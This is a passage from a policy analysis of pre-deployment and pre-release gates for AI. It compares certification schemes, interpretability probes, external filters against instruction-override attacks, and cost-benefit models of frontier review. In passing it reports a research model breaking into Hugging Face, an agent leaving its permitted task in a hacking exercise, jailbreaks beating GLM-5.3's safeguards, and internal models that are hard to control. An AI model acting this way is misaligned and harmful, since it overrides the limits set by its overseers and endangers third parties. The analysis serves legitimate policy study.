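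Saparning reports no trial of the score and gives no numerical thresholds or method for turning test results into points. If the tool misses an allergy in one summary out of 500, one assessor might give it 90 for Risk and another 70, so whether the hospital could use the tool would depend on the assessor.

The proposal also relies too much on cryptography. Each piece of evidence gets a digital fingerprint, which Saparning expects to expose fake audits. A fingerprint can reveal that someone altered a report after filing it, but not that the auditor invented the results before filing it.

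### The open-box argument

Konrad and colleagues use the term "open-box fallacy" for the view that nobody should use AI for sensitive decisions until researchers can explain how it works inside. They accept that studying a model's internal workings can reveal dangers that other tests miss, but deny that it should decide whether a hospital may use the model. Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of their brains, and relies instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to take away their licences.

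They want permission for AI to have six similar properties:

- It covers a stated domain.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- Someone monitors the system after release.
- A named organisation is accountable.
- The people affected can get reasons and appeal.
- The operator has decided in advance what would lead to withdrawal, and who would order it.

Each property gets a 1 if it is present and well documented and a 0 if not, and a single 0 on a required property blocks the deployment. Six 1s only allow an institution to consider the deployment. In a field where nobody can check the outputs, the system may not act on its own, though it could still advise a named person who takes responsibility.

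Under the domain rule, the hospital would have to read the summary tool's logs. If doctors send the tool 1,000 requests in a week and 60 are about doses, only 94% of its use falls within its permission. The hospital could block the dose requests or seek a separate approval for them, but it could no longer claim that the tool only drafts summaries.

The rule would be strict in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA, which found that only 62 (9%) had a prospective study of performance after sale. They also graded the existing arrangements in medicine, credit, hiring, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and gave each at least one low grade. A regulator that applied the rule immediately would have to withdraw many useful products. Scoring with only 0s and 1s is also crude, because a thorough monitoring plan and a barely adequate one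 would both get a 1.

### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues support their argument with a result from *Interpretability without actionability* by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026). The experiment used 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, identified the hazard in only 65 of the 144, or 45%. Basu and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, and it scored 98.2%.

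However, the two percentages measure different things. The 45% is the share of hazards the model caught. The 98.2% is the probe's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random dangerous case above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%.

A fairer comparison is possible with the published figures. The model raised a false alarm on 15.6% of the harmless cases. Suppose the probe is set to the same false alarm rate and catches a share *h* of the hazards. An AUROC of 0.982 leaves an area of only 0.018 above the curve that plots hazards caught against false alarms, so

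0.156 × (1 − *h*) ≤ 0.018

and *h* is at least 88%. The gap would then be at least 43 points, which is still large.

But some of what looks like medical knowledge inside the model may be a difference in writing style. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that only learned to tell the doctor's writing from the patients' would have an AUROC of about 83%.

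The 53-point gap in *The Open-Box Fallacy* is between two ways of detecting hazards, measured before any attempt at correction, although the abstract describes it as a gap between internal representations and "output correction". The best correction method pushed the model's internal activity in the direction associated with correct answers. It fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards (24%) and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct answers. Another method found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 changed none of the results.

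This is decent evidence that finding information inside a model doesn't provide a reliable way to fix its answers, at least for a small model and these methods. It's a weaker argument against using internal evidence at a gate. If the probe worked on real patient messages, a hospital could have a nurse read every case it flagged, without correcting the model.

### Certifying the application

*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, explains in more detail how a certifier would examine a finished product. A certification authority chooses a property, such as security, and writes a plan for checking it. An accredited laboratory carries out the plan, and the authority signs the certificate if the evidence is good enough.

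The checks cover the model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its responses to prompts, and the finished output as the product uses it. If the developer keeps the training secret, the certifier relies on the available documents or leaves that part out.

Ordinary software certification compares an output with the one the designers expected. That doesn't work well for a language model, which may produce several acceptable answers, so the plan branches. For example, if a discharge summary lists the patient's allergies, the next check might compare them with the patient's record. If it refers to an attached list, the next check might be whether the list is attached. Any route through the plan that meets the requirements can lead to a certificate.

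Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on three modules of an application that checks the security of cloud systems.

| Module | Property | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends which security checks to run | Same choices when the list of options is reordered | No limit set in the worked example | 52% to 76% of choices changed on average, depending on the model |
| Explains the results | Readable by a final-year school student | One readable explanation in five tries, for every result | Failed with all four versions of the prompt |
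| Writes configuration files | Contains basic security settings | One secure file in ten tries | One model passed with all four versions, an older one with two |

The experiment is encouraging because it shows that the procedure can fail a product. The explanations had short enough sentences but failed because they used too many unfamiliar words. The experiment also shows why a certificate has to name the model, since replacing one model with another changed the result for the configuration files.

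The pass marks are the weak part. In the worked example, a recommendation module gets a certificate even though reordering the options changed 64% of its choices. The certificate would record this number, but a busy buyer might notice only the certificate. The older model also passed with one version of the prompt when only one of its ten files was secure. That is acceptable if the product generates ten files and reliably picks the secure one. If the product uses the first file it gets, that file will be insecure nine times out of ten. By the same standard, a summary tool would pass if only one in ten of its drafts included every allergy.

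Bena and colleagues acknowledge that the authority must define all acceptable behaviours by hand, which is a heavy burden, and that the scheme's real-world use is still limited.

### Filters that the developer does not run

Approving a system for one use has little effect if it will also perform others. In *Biosecure-LLM Framework*, Palmer, Potter and colleagues propose enforcing the limits with filters outside the model. An input filter checks each request, and any documents the system has retrieved, for attempts to override the system's instructions. It also compares any organisms and techniques in the request with official control lists. An output filter looks for dangerous practical detail, such as step-by-step procedures, and replaces it before the user sees the answer.

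Because the filters are separate from the model, another organisation can run them, and Palmer and colleagues suggest a regulator or an independent certification body. They argue that developers shouldn't control the filters because strict ones cost money and annoy customers. Each time a filter intervened, it would record which rule it had applied, using a log that nobody could secretly alter. A hospital could then prove that its tool had refused a dosing question and show why.

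They call the design a proof of concept but report no test results, so it is unknown how much it would block or how many legitimate questions it would refuse. The log can hide patients' details, but the filter has to read them, so the hospital would be giving an outside body access to its records. An independent body also has a bias toward blocking, because people would blame it for a harmful answer it let through but seldom for a useful one it blocked. And the filters only work if all traffic passes through them, which someone running a downloaded model can easily avoid.

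### Three layers and their combined probability

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose certifying an AI agent's safeguards in three separate layers. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents and bring water to any who need it. Before the robot sets off, the user layer checks that the plan follows the carer's instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer then checks actual conditions, and might cancel one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in the room. While the robot moves, the functional layer limits its force and prevents collisions.

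They argue that no single check can do all this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Nobody can approve the robot's movements before it starts moving. Each layer also assumes that the one before it did its job, so the probability that all three hold is

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

If each of the three probabilities is 0.99, their product is 0.99³, or about 0.97. At least one layer would fail in about 30 of every 1,000 runs. The formula doesn't require the layers to be independent, because the second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier layers.

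Often a certifier will know only how reliable each layer is by itself. The worst case is that they all fail on different runs, which gives

P(safe) ≥ 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

Each of the three layers guards against a different danger, so all three must hold. If each fails in 1% of runs, the chance that all three hold is at most 0.99, reached only if they all fail on the same runs. If the layers were backups for one another, harm would require all three to fail, which would happen once in a million runs if the failures were independent.

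For the robot, Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which multiply to 0.857. They wrongly present another formula as a lower bound. It gives 0.830, while the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826. The formula is an upper bound, so a certifier who relied on it would overstate the robot's safety. The two exact formulas should also agree, but they give 0.857 and 0.826, so the illustrative inputs are inconsistent.

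Measuring the probabilities is harder. By the rule of three, a certifier would need about 300 independent, failure-free runs of each layer to support a figure of 0.99. But the steps in an agent's work depend on earlier steps, and Bensalem and colleagues concede that existing statistical methods don't fully handle this. They treat the formulas as a target for certifiers, who can't yet base certificates on them.

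### Too many uses and too many updates

Assessing every deployment from scratch would be impractical. If 5,000 hospitals each had ten uses for AI, they would need 50,000 approvals. A team that completed 25 a year would need 2,000 years, so finishing in one year would take 2,000 teams.

Most uses probably don't need approval. Regulators could exempt low-stakes ones, such as drafting routine letters. For higher-stakes uses such as writing discharge summaries, a vendor could get one approval for its tool, and each hospital could then run a shorter check with its own records and staff. This would miss some local problems but would be far better than no check. General assistants are harder to regulate because a doctor can type anything into one. Konrad and colleagues reply that training a model for every purpose doesn't give it permission for every purpose. That is right in principle, but somebody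 still has to read the logs or block unapproved requests.

Updates multiply the work because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, a new model means new probabilities for all the layers that use it. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes automating much of the retesting. Each test result becomes a record that software can read, tied to the exact version of the component tested. When developers combine components, rules determine what the old results imply for the new system. An automatic gate blocks the release if a required result is missing or too low. Zhao demonstrates this approach with a prototype for a system that looks up documents before it answers.

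This suits the hospital well. Software could run each new version on 3,000 old records overnight and compare the allergies in its summaries with those in the database. Doctors would need to examine only the mismatches.

The rules for combining results are less convincing. In one of Zhao's examples, two models score 0.8 and 0.6 for resistance to attack, and the pair gets the lower score. This is a convention and doesn't prove that the pair is that resistant, though it looks cautious. Two components can each behave well alone but fail together, for instance if one shortens a patient's record and the other assumes the record is complete. Whoever runs the gate would still have to test the whole system after an important change.

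### Dangers that come with the model

Konrad and colleagues address open-weight models by placing the duty on whoever builds the model into an important service, though they admit that enforcement is harder. This works for a hospital or a bank, which regulators can find and which has a reputation to protect. It does nothing about people who download a model to misuse it, such as criminals who want help with a cyberattack, because they won't apply for permission.

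Some dangers arise before a model has a use to approve. For example, the research model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. An agent can also leave its permitted task on its own, as Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's hacking exercise, and a certificate limited to that exercise wouldn't have stopped the model.

Saparning argues that safety work on models alone will always fail because harm comes from how people deploy them. This is persuasive for harms such as biased hiring tools and missed allergies. It is much less persuasive for help with biological weapons, where the model's ability is itself the danger and would remain even if every approved deployment were harmless.

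It is therefore better to have both kinds of gate and use them for different purposes. A gate for models could cover the few frontier models and test only for severe dangers, including those that arise during internal use. A gate for deployments could cover the many products that affect someone's health, job or money, and could reuse the results of the model tests. The main risk of combining them is that buyers will treat approval of the model as approval of everything built on it. China's Ministry of Public Security has already warned companies against a similar assumption.

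## Arguments for and against making release conditional

A compulsory gate for frontier models might prevent a disaster, but it would also delay many safe models. People who argue about it usually compare the models to aeroplanes or medicines, but they mostly disagree about a few quantities that nobody has measured, such as how often a test would catch a dangerous model and how much harm a month's delay would do.

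### The case for a compulsory check

American developers can currently decline to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine a model before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the country would never tolerate this for other products that could endanger the public. Sexton proposes independently reviewing every frontier model and blocking the release of any that fails.

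The main argument for checking a system before release is that some harms can't be undone. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes, but nobody can recall a virus, or model parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. A mistaken delay is usually easier to repair, because customers still get the model, perhaps a month late. But a delay can also do permanent harm, since a patient may die waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped someone find sooner.

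Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the model. A criminal could use the model to attack the network of a bank that had no part in the decision to release it, and the developer may be unable to pay for the damage.

Rivalry strengthens the incentive to release a model too early. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs another month of safety work. Launching now would take $500 million of sales from a rival that waited. It would also add $400 million of expected harm, and the developer might have to pay $40 million of that in damages. Each developer does better by launching, whatever the other does. If both launch, neither gains any sales, and outsiders bear $720 million of expected harm. If a rule made both wait, neither would lose sales to the other.

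There is some evidence of this pressure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the three top AI companies have all retreated from their own safety promises, or found ways around them, in the past two years. On the other hand, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September when no law required it to. The argument for a law is that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies choosing to hold models back.

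To limit the burden, Sexton would make any block temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and would give new models first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure. But the memo doesn't define how much risk is too much. An essay in Just Security suggests starting with the cyber benchmark in Trump's June order, arguing that it would be a solid basis for a compulsory review if the government were willing to make it binding. That would set a threshold for cyber risk, leaving thresholds for other dangers to be set later.

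### The case against

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues against making release conditional. Lyons thinks the comparison with medicines fails because a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, whereas a language model receives an almost endless variety of requests and even its developers can't predict or eliminate its false statements. Lyons concludes that a government certificate would give the public "at most a false sense of security".

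This is a good argument against certifying that a model is safe in general. It is much weaker against a narrow test, because a tester doesn't have to predict every answer to find out that a model can break into a hospital's network. Lyons also makes medicines sound more predictable than they are. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and it stayed on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

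Lyons would rely on companies and courts. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's hacking ability in its own tests and restricted the model without being told to. Companies know their models best and have reputations to protect, and lawsuits would gradually show which design choices cause injuries. Lyons admits that this is slower and messier than licensing. That is a serious drawback when the first injury could be enormous. The approach also assumes that every developer will behave as Anthropic did in April.

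Other critics worry more about lost progress. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, believes any federal regulation would delay AI's benefits and make the United States fall behind China, according to Fortune (2026).

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute dislikes drug-style approval for AI and expects it to lead to regulatory capture and political favouritism. But in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), he prefers it to the improvised restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, because a process set by Congress would at least include published reasons and a way to appeal. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), published the day of the June order, had warned that the order's voluntary reviews could turn into gatekeeping. If both were right, rejecting a statutory gate may lead to an unofficial one.

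### Putting numbers on the disagreement

For a single model, the argument comes down to this:

net benefit = *p* × *s* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* − *D*

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the model is unacceptable | 1% |
| *s* | Chance that the gate stops an unacceptable model | 70% or 40% |
| *H* | Harm averted by stopping it | $100 billion |
| *f* | Chance that the gate wrongly blocks an acceptable model | 5% |
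| *B* | Cost of one wrongful block | $5 billion |
| *D* | Cost of the delay to every model | $0.3 billion |

The values are invented. With *s* at 70%, the gate averts 0.01 × 0.7 × $100 billion, or $0.7 billion, of expected harm per model. Wrongful blocks cost about $0.25 billion and delay costs $0.3 billion, so society gains about $0.15 billion. With *s* at 40%, society loses about $0.15 billion. The gate breaks even when *s* is about 55%.

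The other inputs matter just as much. Each row below changes one of them and keeps *s* at 70%.

| Change | Net benefit per model |
|---|---|
| 2% of models are unacceptable | +$0.86 billion |
| 0.5% of models are unacceptable | −$0.20 billion |
| The harm averted is $50 billion | −$0.20 billion |
| The gate blocks 10% of acceptable models | −$0.10 billion |
| The review causes no extra delay | +$0.45 billion |
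| The delay costs three times as much | −$0.45 billion |

Two people who disagree only about whether one model in 50 or one in 200 is unacceptable will reach opposite conclusions about the gate. Lyons is right that nobody can measure the probability that a model is unacceptable well. But the uncertainty doesn't favour either side, because not knowing the probability is no reason to treat it as zero.

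The formula can also account for a false sense of security. If users and officials became careless about models that had passed, the 30% of unacceptable models that slipped through would do more harm than they would have done without a gate. They would have to do about 50% more harm to cancel the gate's net benefit. That seems a lot, but a gate that catches only 40% of unacceptable models has no net benefit even without this effect.

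Even a worthwhile gate would look bad. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models were unacceptable, and the gate stopped seven of them along with about 50 of the 990 acceptable ones. Nearly nine in ten companies that complained about a block would be right, while nobody would see the harm the gate had prevented. Officials would also feel pressure to block more models, since people would remember any dangerous one they let through.

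A stricter pass mark would stop more models of both kinds. With these inputs, raising *s* from 40% to 70% is worthwhile if it raises *f* by less than about six percentage points.

Better testing can raise the catch rate, *s*, without that trade-off, and it is cheap by comparison. Sexton wants to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million. If CAISI reviewed 20 models a year, an increase to $100 million would cost about $4 million per model. Each extra percentage point of *s* is worth $10 million per model here, so a gain of half a point would more than cover the cost.

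The formula leaves out some things that favour a gate. Developers who expect a test would probably fix some faults beforehand. People may also reasonably pay more to avoid one $100 billion disaster than a hundred losses of $1 billion each, and a dollar figure is a poor measure of a catastrophe that kills many people.

### What delay costs, and who can afford it

If a 30-day review costs $0.3 billion, or $10 million a day, a 90-day review costs $0.9 billion. At that price, even a gate that caught every unacceptable model would cost more than it saved. Sacks therefore had a point when he called the June order's cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer". He thought the cut would let laboratories take part without delaying releases at all, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*.

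A thirty-day delay could still matter to customers. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review could delay new capabilities for companies that build on frontier models. For example, if a new model missed fewer allergies in discharge summaries, a hospital waiting for it would have to use the worse model for another month.

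Part of the developer's lost revenue isn't a loss to society, because customers will use an older model or buy from a competitor in the meantime. A delay can also do some good. Lawfare describes the June order's early access period as a chance to find and patch vulnerabilities before the public gets the model. If defenders use the time well, the attacks they prevent would offset some of *D*.

Fixed costs create a higher entry barrier for developers that spend less on their models. Suppose secure storage, outside testers and extra staff add $20 million to a launch. That adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Lyons adds that licensing pushes companies to make their products more alike, which leaves them fewer ways to compete.

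In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) replies that rules based on training compute would apply to perhaps five to ten giant companies, for which compliance is a small part of the cost of development, and that start-ups couldn't afford to train frontier models anyway. That was a fair reply in 2024, but it depends on frontier training staying very expensive. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms made training much cheaper. If a company could train a dangerous model cheaply, regulators would have to choose between exempting it and charging it a fee it could barely afford. The government could avoid this choice by paying for a small developer's first review.

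### Aircraft, medicines and banks

Some of the comparisons are less exact than they sound. Sexton lists cars among the products that the United States vets before they reach the public. But for crash safety, American carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests some of them later and can order recalls. This system is closer to what AI companies already do than to what Sexton wants.

Aviation has a real pre-deployment gate and a very good safety record. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crashes between February 2009 and January 2025. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff and detailed knowledge to check everything itself, so it delegates much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

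Certification went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. During flight testing, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and it let the software act on a single sensor's reading. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

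After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the fault. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair, and grounded them only after the second crash. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing far more than a slower certification would have.

An AI tester could easily make the first mistake by approving an early version of a model and missing the developer's later changes. The second mistake is harder to fix with better tests, because the FAA already had a frightening estimate and the power to act on it. In the formula, *s* is the chance that a test finds the danger multiplied by the chance that officials then stop the model. If tests found 80% of unacceptable models and officials stopped two-thirds of those, *s* would be 53%, just below the level at which the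 illustrative gate breaks even.

Aviation also became safe by investigating crashes and correcting the cause in every similar plane. This method works for AI faults that happen often and do limited damage, but for catastrophic faults it would mean waiting for a catastrophe before correcting the cause.

The history of drug regulation offers strong arguments for requiring approval before release, but also against making approval slow. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries, but very few in the United States.

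Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers, and reviews became faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had taken away 56,000 at most. The study compared slower review with faster review, so it doesn't show that patients would be better off with no review, but it does support spending more on CAISI.

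Sexton accepts that the FDA can take years or decades to act, although the memo's example is a sunscreen ingredient. The agency can be quick in an emergency, and it authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in the United States three weeks after the application. Trials account for most of the time a new drug takes, because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. AI tests are much faster. But a drug may sell for decades, while a frontier model may have a successor in six months, so a one-month delay would use up about a sixth of the model's time at the frontier.

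Hassabis's proposed watchdog and Amodei's evaluators based inside the company are both modelled on financial regulation. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a warning about both. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, long after it got its licence. Supervisors saw many of the problems, and 31 of their findings were still unresolved when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Evaluators with inside access can therefore find a danger months in advance and still achieve little, unless a rule requires someone to act by a certain date.

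### Models that stay inside the company

A gate at public release would not cover models that developers never release, and this gap is growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and reported that many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely.

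These opinions are anonymous and don't measure how dangerous the models are, but they are consistent with the break-in at Hugging Face, for which an unreleased model was mainly responsible.

Staff at AI companies and other researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal and give the public access only through finished products. A release gate would make that option more attractive, because a developer that kept its best model internal would avoid the review. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

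A gate could push some models into internal use, where they may be more dangerous. If a model failed because it tended to escape human control, the law would keep it away from customers, who mostly give an AI small tasks with limited access. But the developer could still run thousands of copies on its own systems, with access to the company's source code. Any law that can block a release therefore needs a rule about what the company may do with a model that fails.

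Belfield would also have regulators eventually approve particular training runs before they begin, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A second review before staff use the model widely, like the one OpenAI conducts itself, would let officials judge the model as well as the developer's plans.

### Open weights

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own apps in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It first removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

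*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot deserves some credit for voluntarily weakening its own product, but the cuts removed fewer than ten of the 57 points the new model would otherwise have gained over K3. General programming skill seems to account for most of a model's hacking skill, so a developer can't remove much of the hacking skill without making the model worse at programming.

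One weakness of Moonshot's rule is that the least careful laboratory sets the limit for everyone, because a developer may publish any model that is no better at hacking than the best one already available. Given DeepSeek's score of 85.7%, Moonshot could have published a somewhat more dangerous model than it did.

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers before releasing the weights, and that order is worth copying. For up to 12 days, people could use the model while Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. A law could require a longer period for powerful open models, say 60 days, with outside testers at work throughout. Because customers could use the model in the meantime, the delay would do much less harm than an ordinary one. It would mainly hurt people who need to run the model on their own computers, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to outside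 servers.

### Models from abroad

Critics of American regulation often say that foreign developers will soon release the same capabilities anyway. During the debate over the executive order, one of Trump's science and technology advisers predicted that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. Tech Policy Press reported that the adviser wanted to strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

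The prediction was right. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Zhipu published GLM-5.3 about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a slightly longer gap. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

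How much harm has followed is less clear. Blanco reported that by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But that is a short time, and hackers don't usually say which model they used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, cites public reports that somebody used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks around the end of September.

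An American gate has little power over foreign models that anyone can download. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing, so the threat of losing American sales would give Alibaba little reason to submit Qwen for testing. The law could forbid Airbnb to use an untested model, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading one.

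A strict gate could also make American companies depend more on Chinese models. The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and because no American open model is comparable at the same price. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. If a gate discouraged American developers from publishing open weights, more businesses would come to rely on Chinese models that are slow to replace. Among American open models, only those near the frontier should therefore have to pass the gate.

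Regulation would not necessarily make the United States lose the AI race with China. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite China's own filing rule, although the tests it requires are much lighter than a serious test for dangerous capabilities would be.

The stronger objection is that foreign models reduce *H*, the harm that an American gate averts. Suppose hackers could use a dangerous model for two years before defences caught up, doing $100 billion of damage spread evenly over that time. If a foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent model after six months, blocking the American one averts only the first $25 billion. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged and *s* at 70%, the gate produces a net loss of about $0.37 billion per model.

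Blocking release could still be worthwhile if defenders used the six months well. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. But in the example, defenders would have to prevent about 70% of the damage that the foreign model would otherwise do. The case for a long American block is therefore weak for cyberattacks. A short delay that gives defenders early access is much easier to justify.

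The argument that a gate achieves little if foreign developers release similar models applies to misuse, because a hacker who already has one good model gains little from a second, but not to a model that does damage by itself. If an American model is likely to break out of its developer's systems, blocking it prevents the damage that model could do, whether or not a Chinese laboratory has a similar one. A gate against loss of control would therefore keep most of its value despite foreign competition, but it would have to come before the developer's own staff start using the model.
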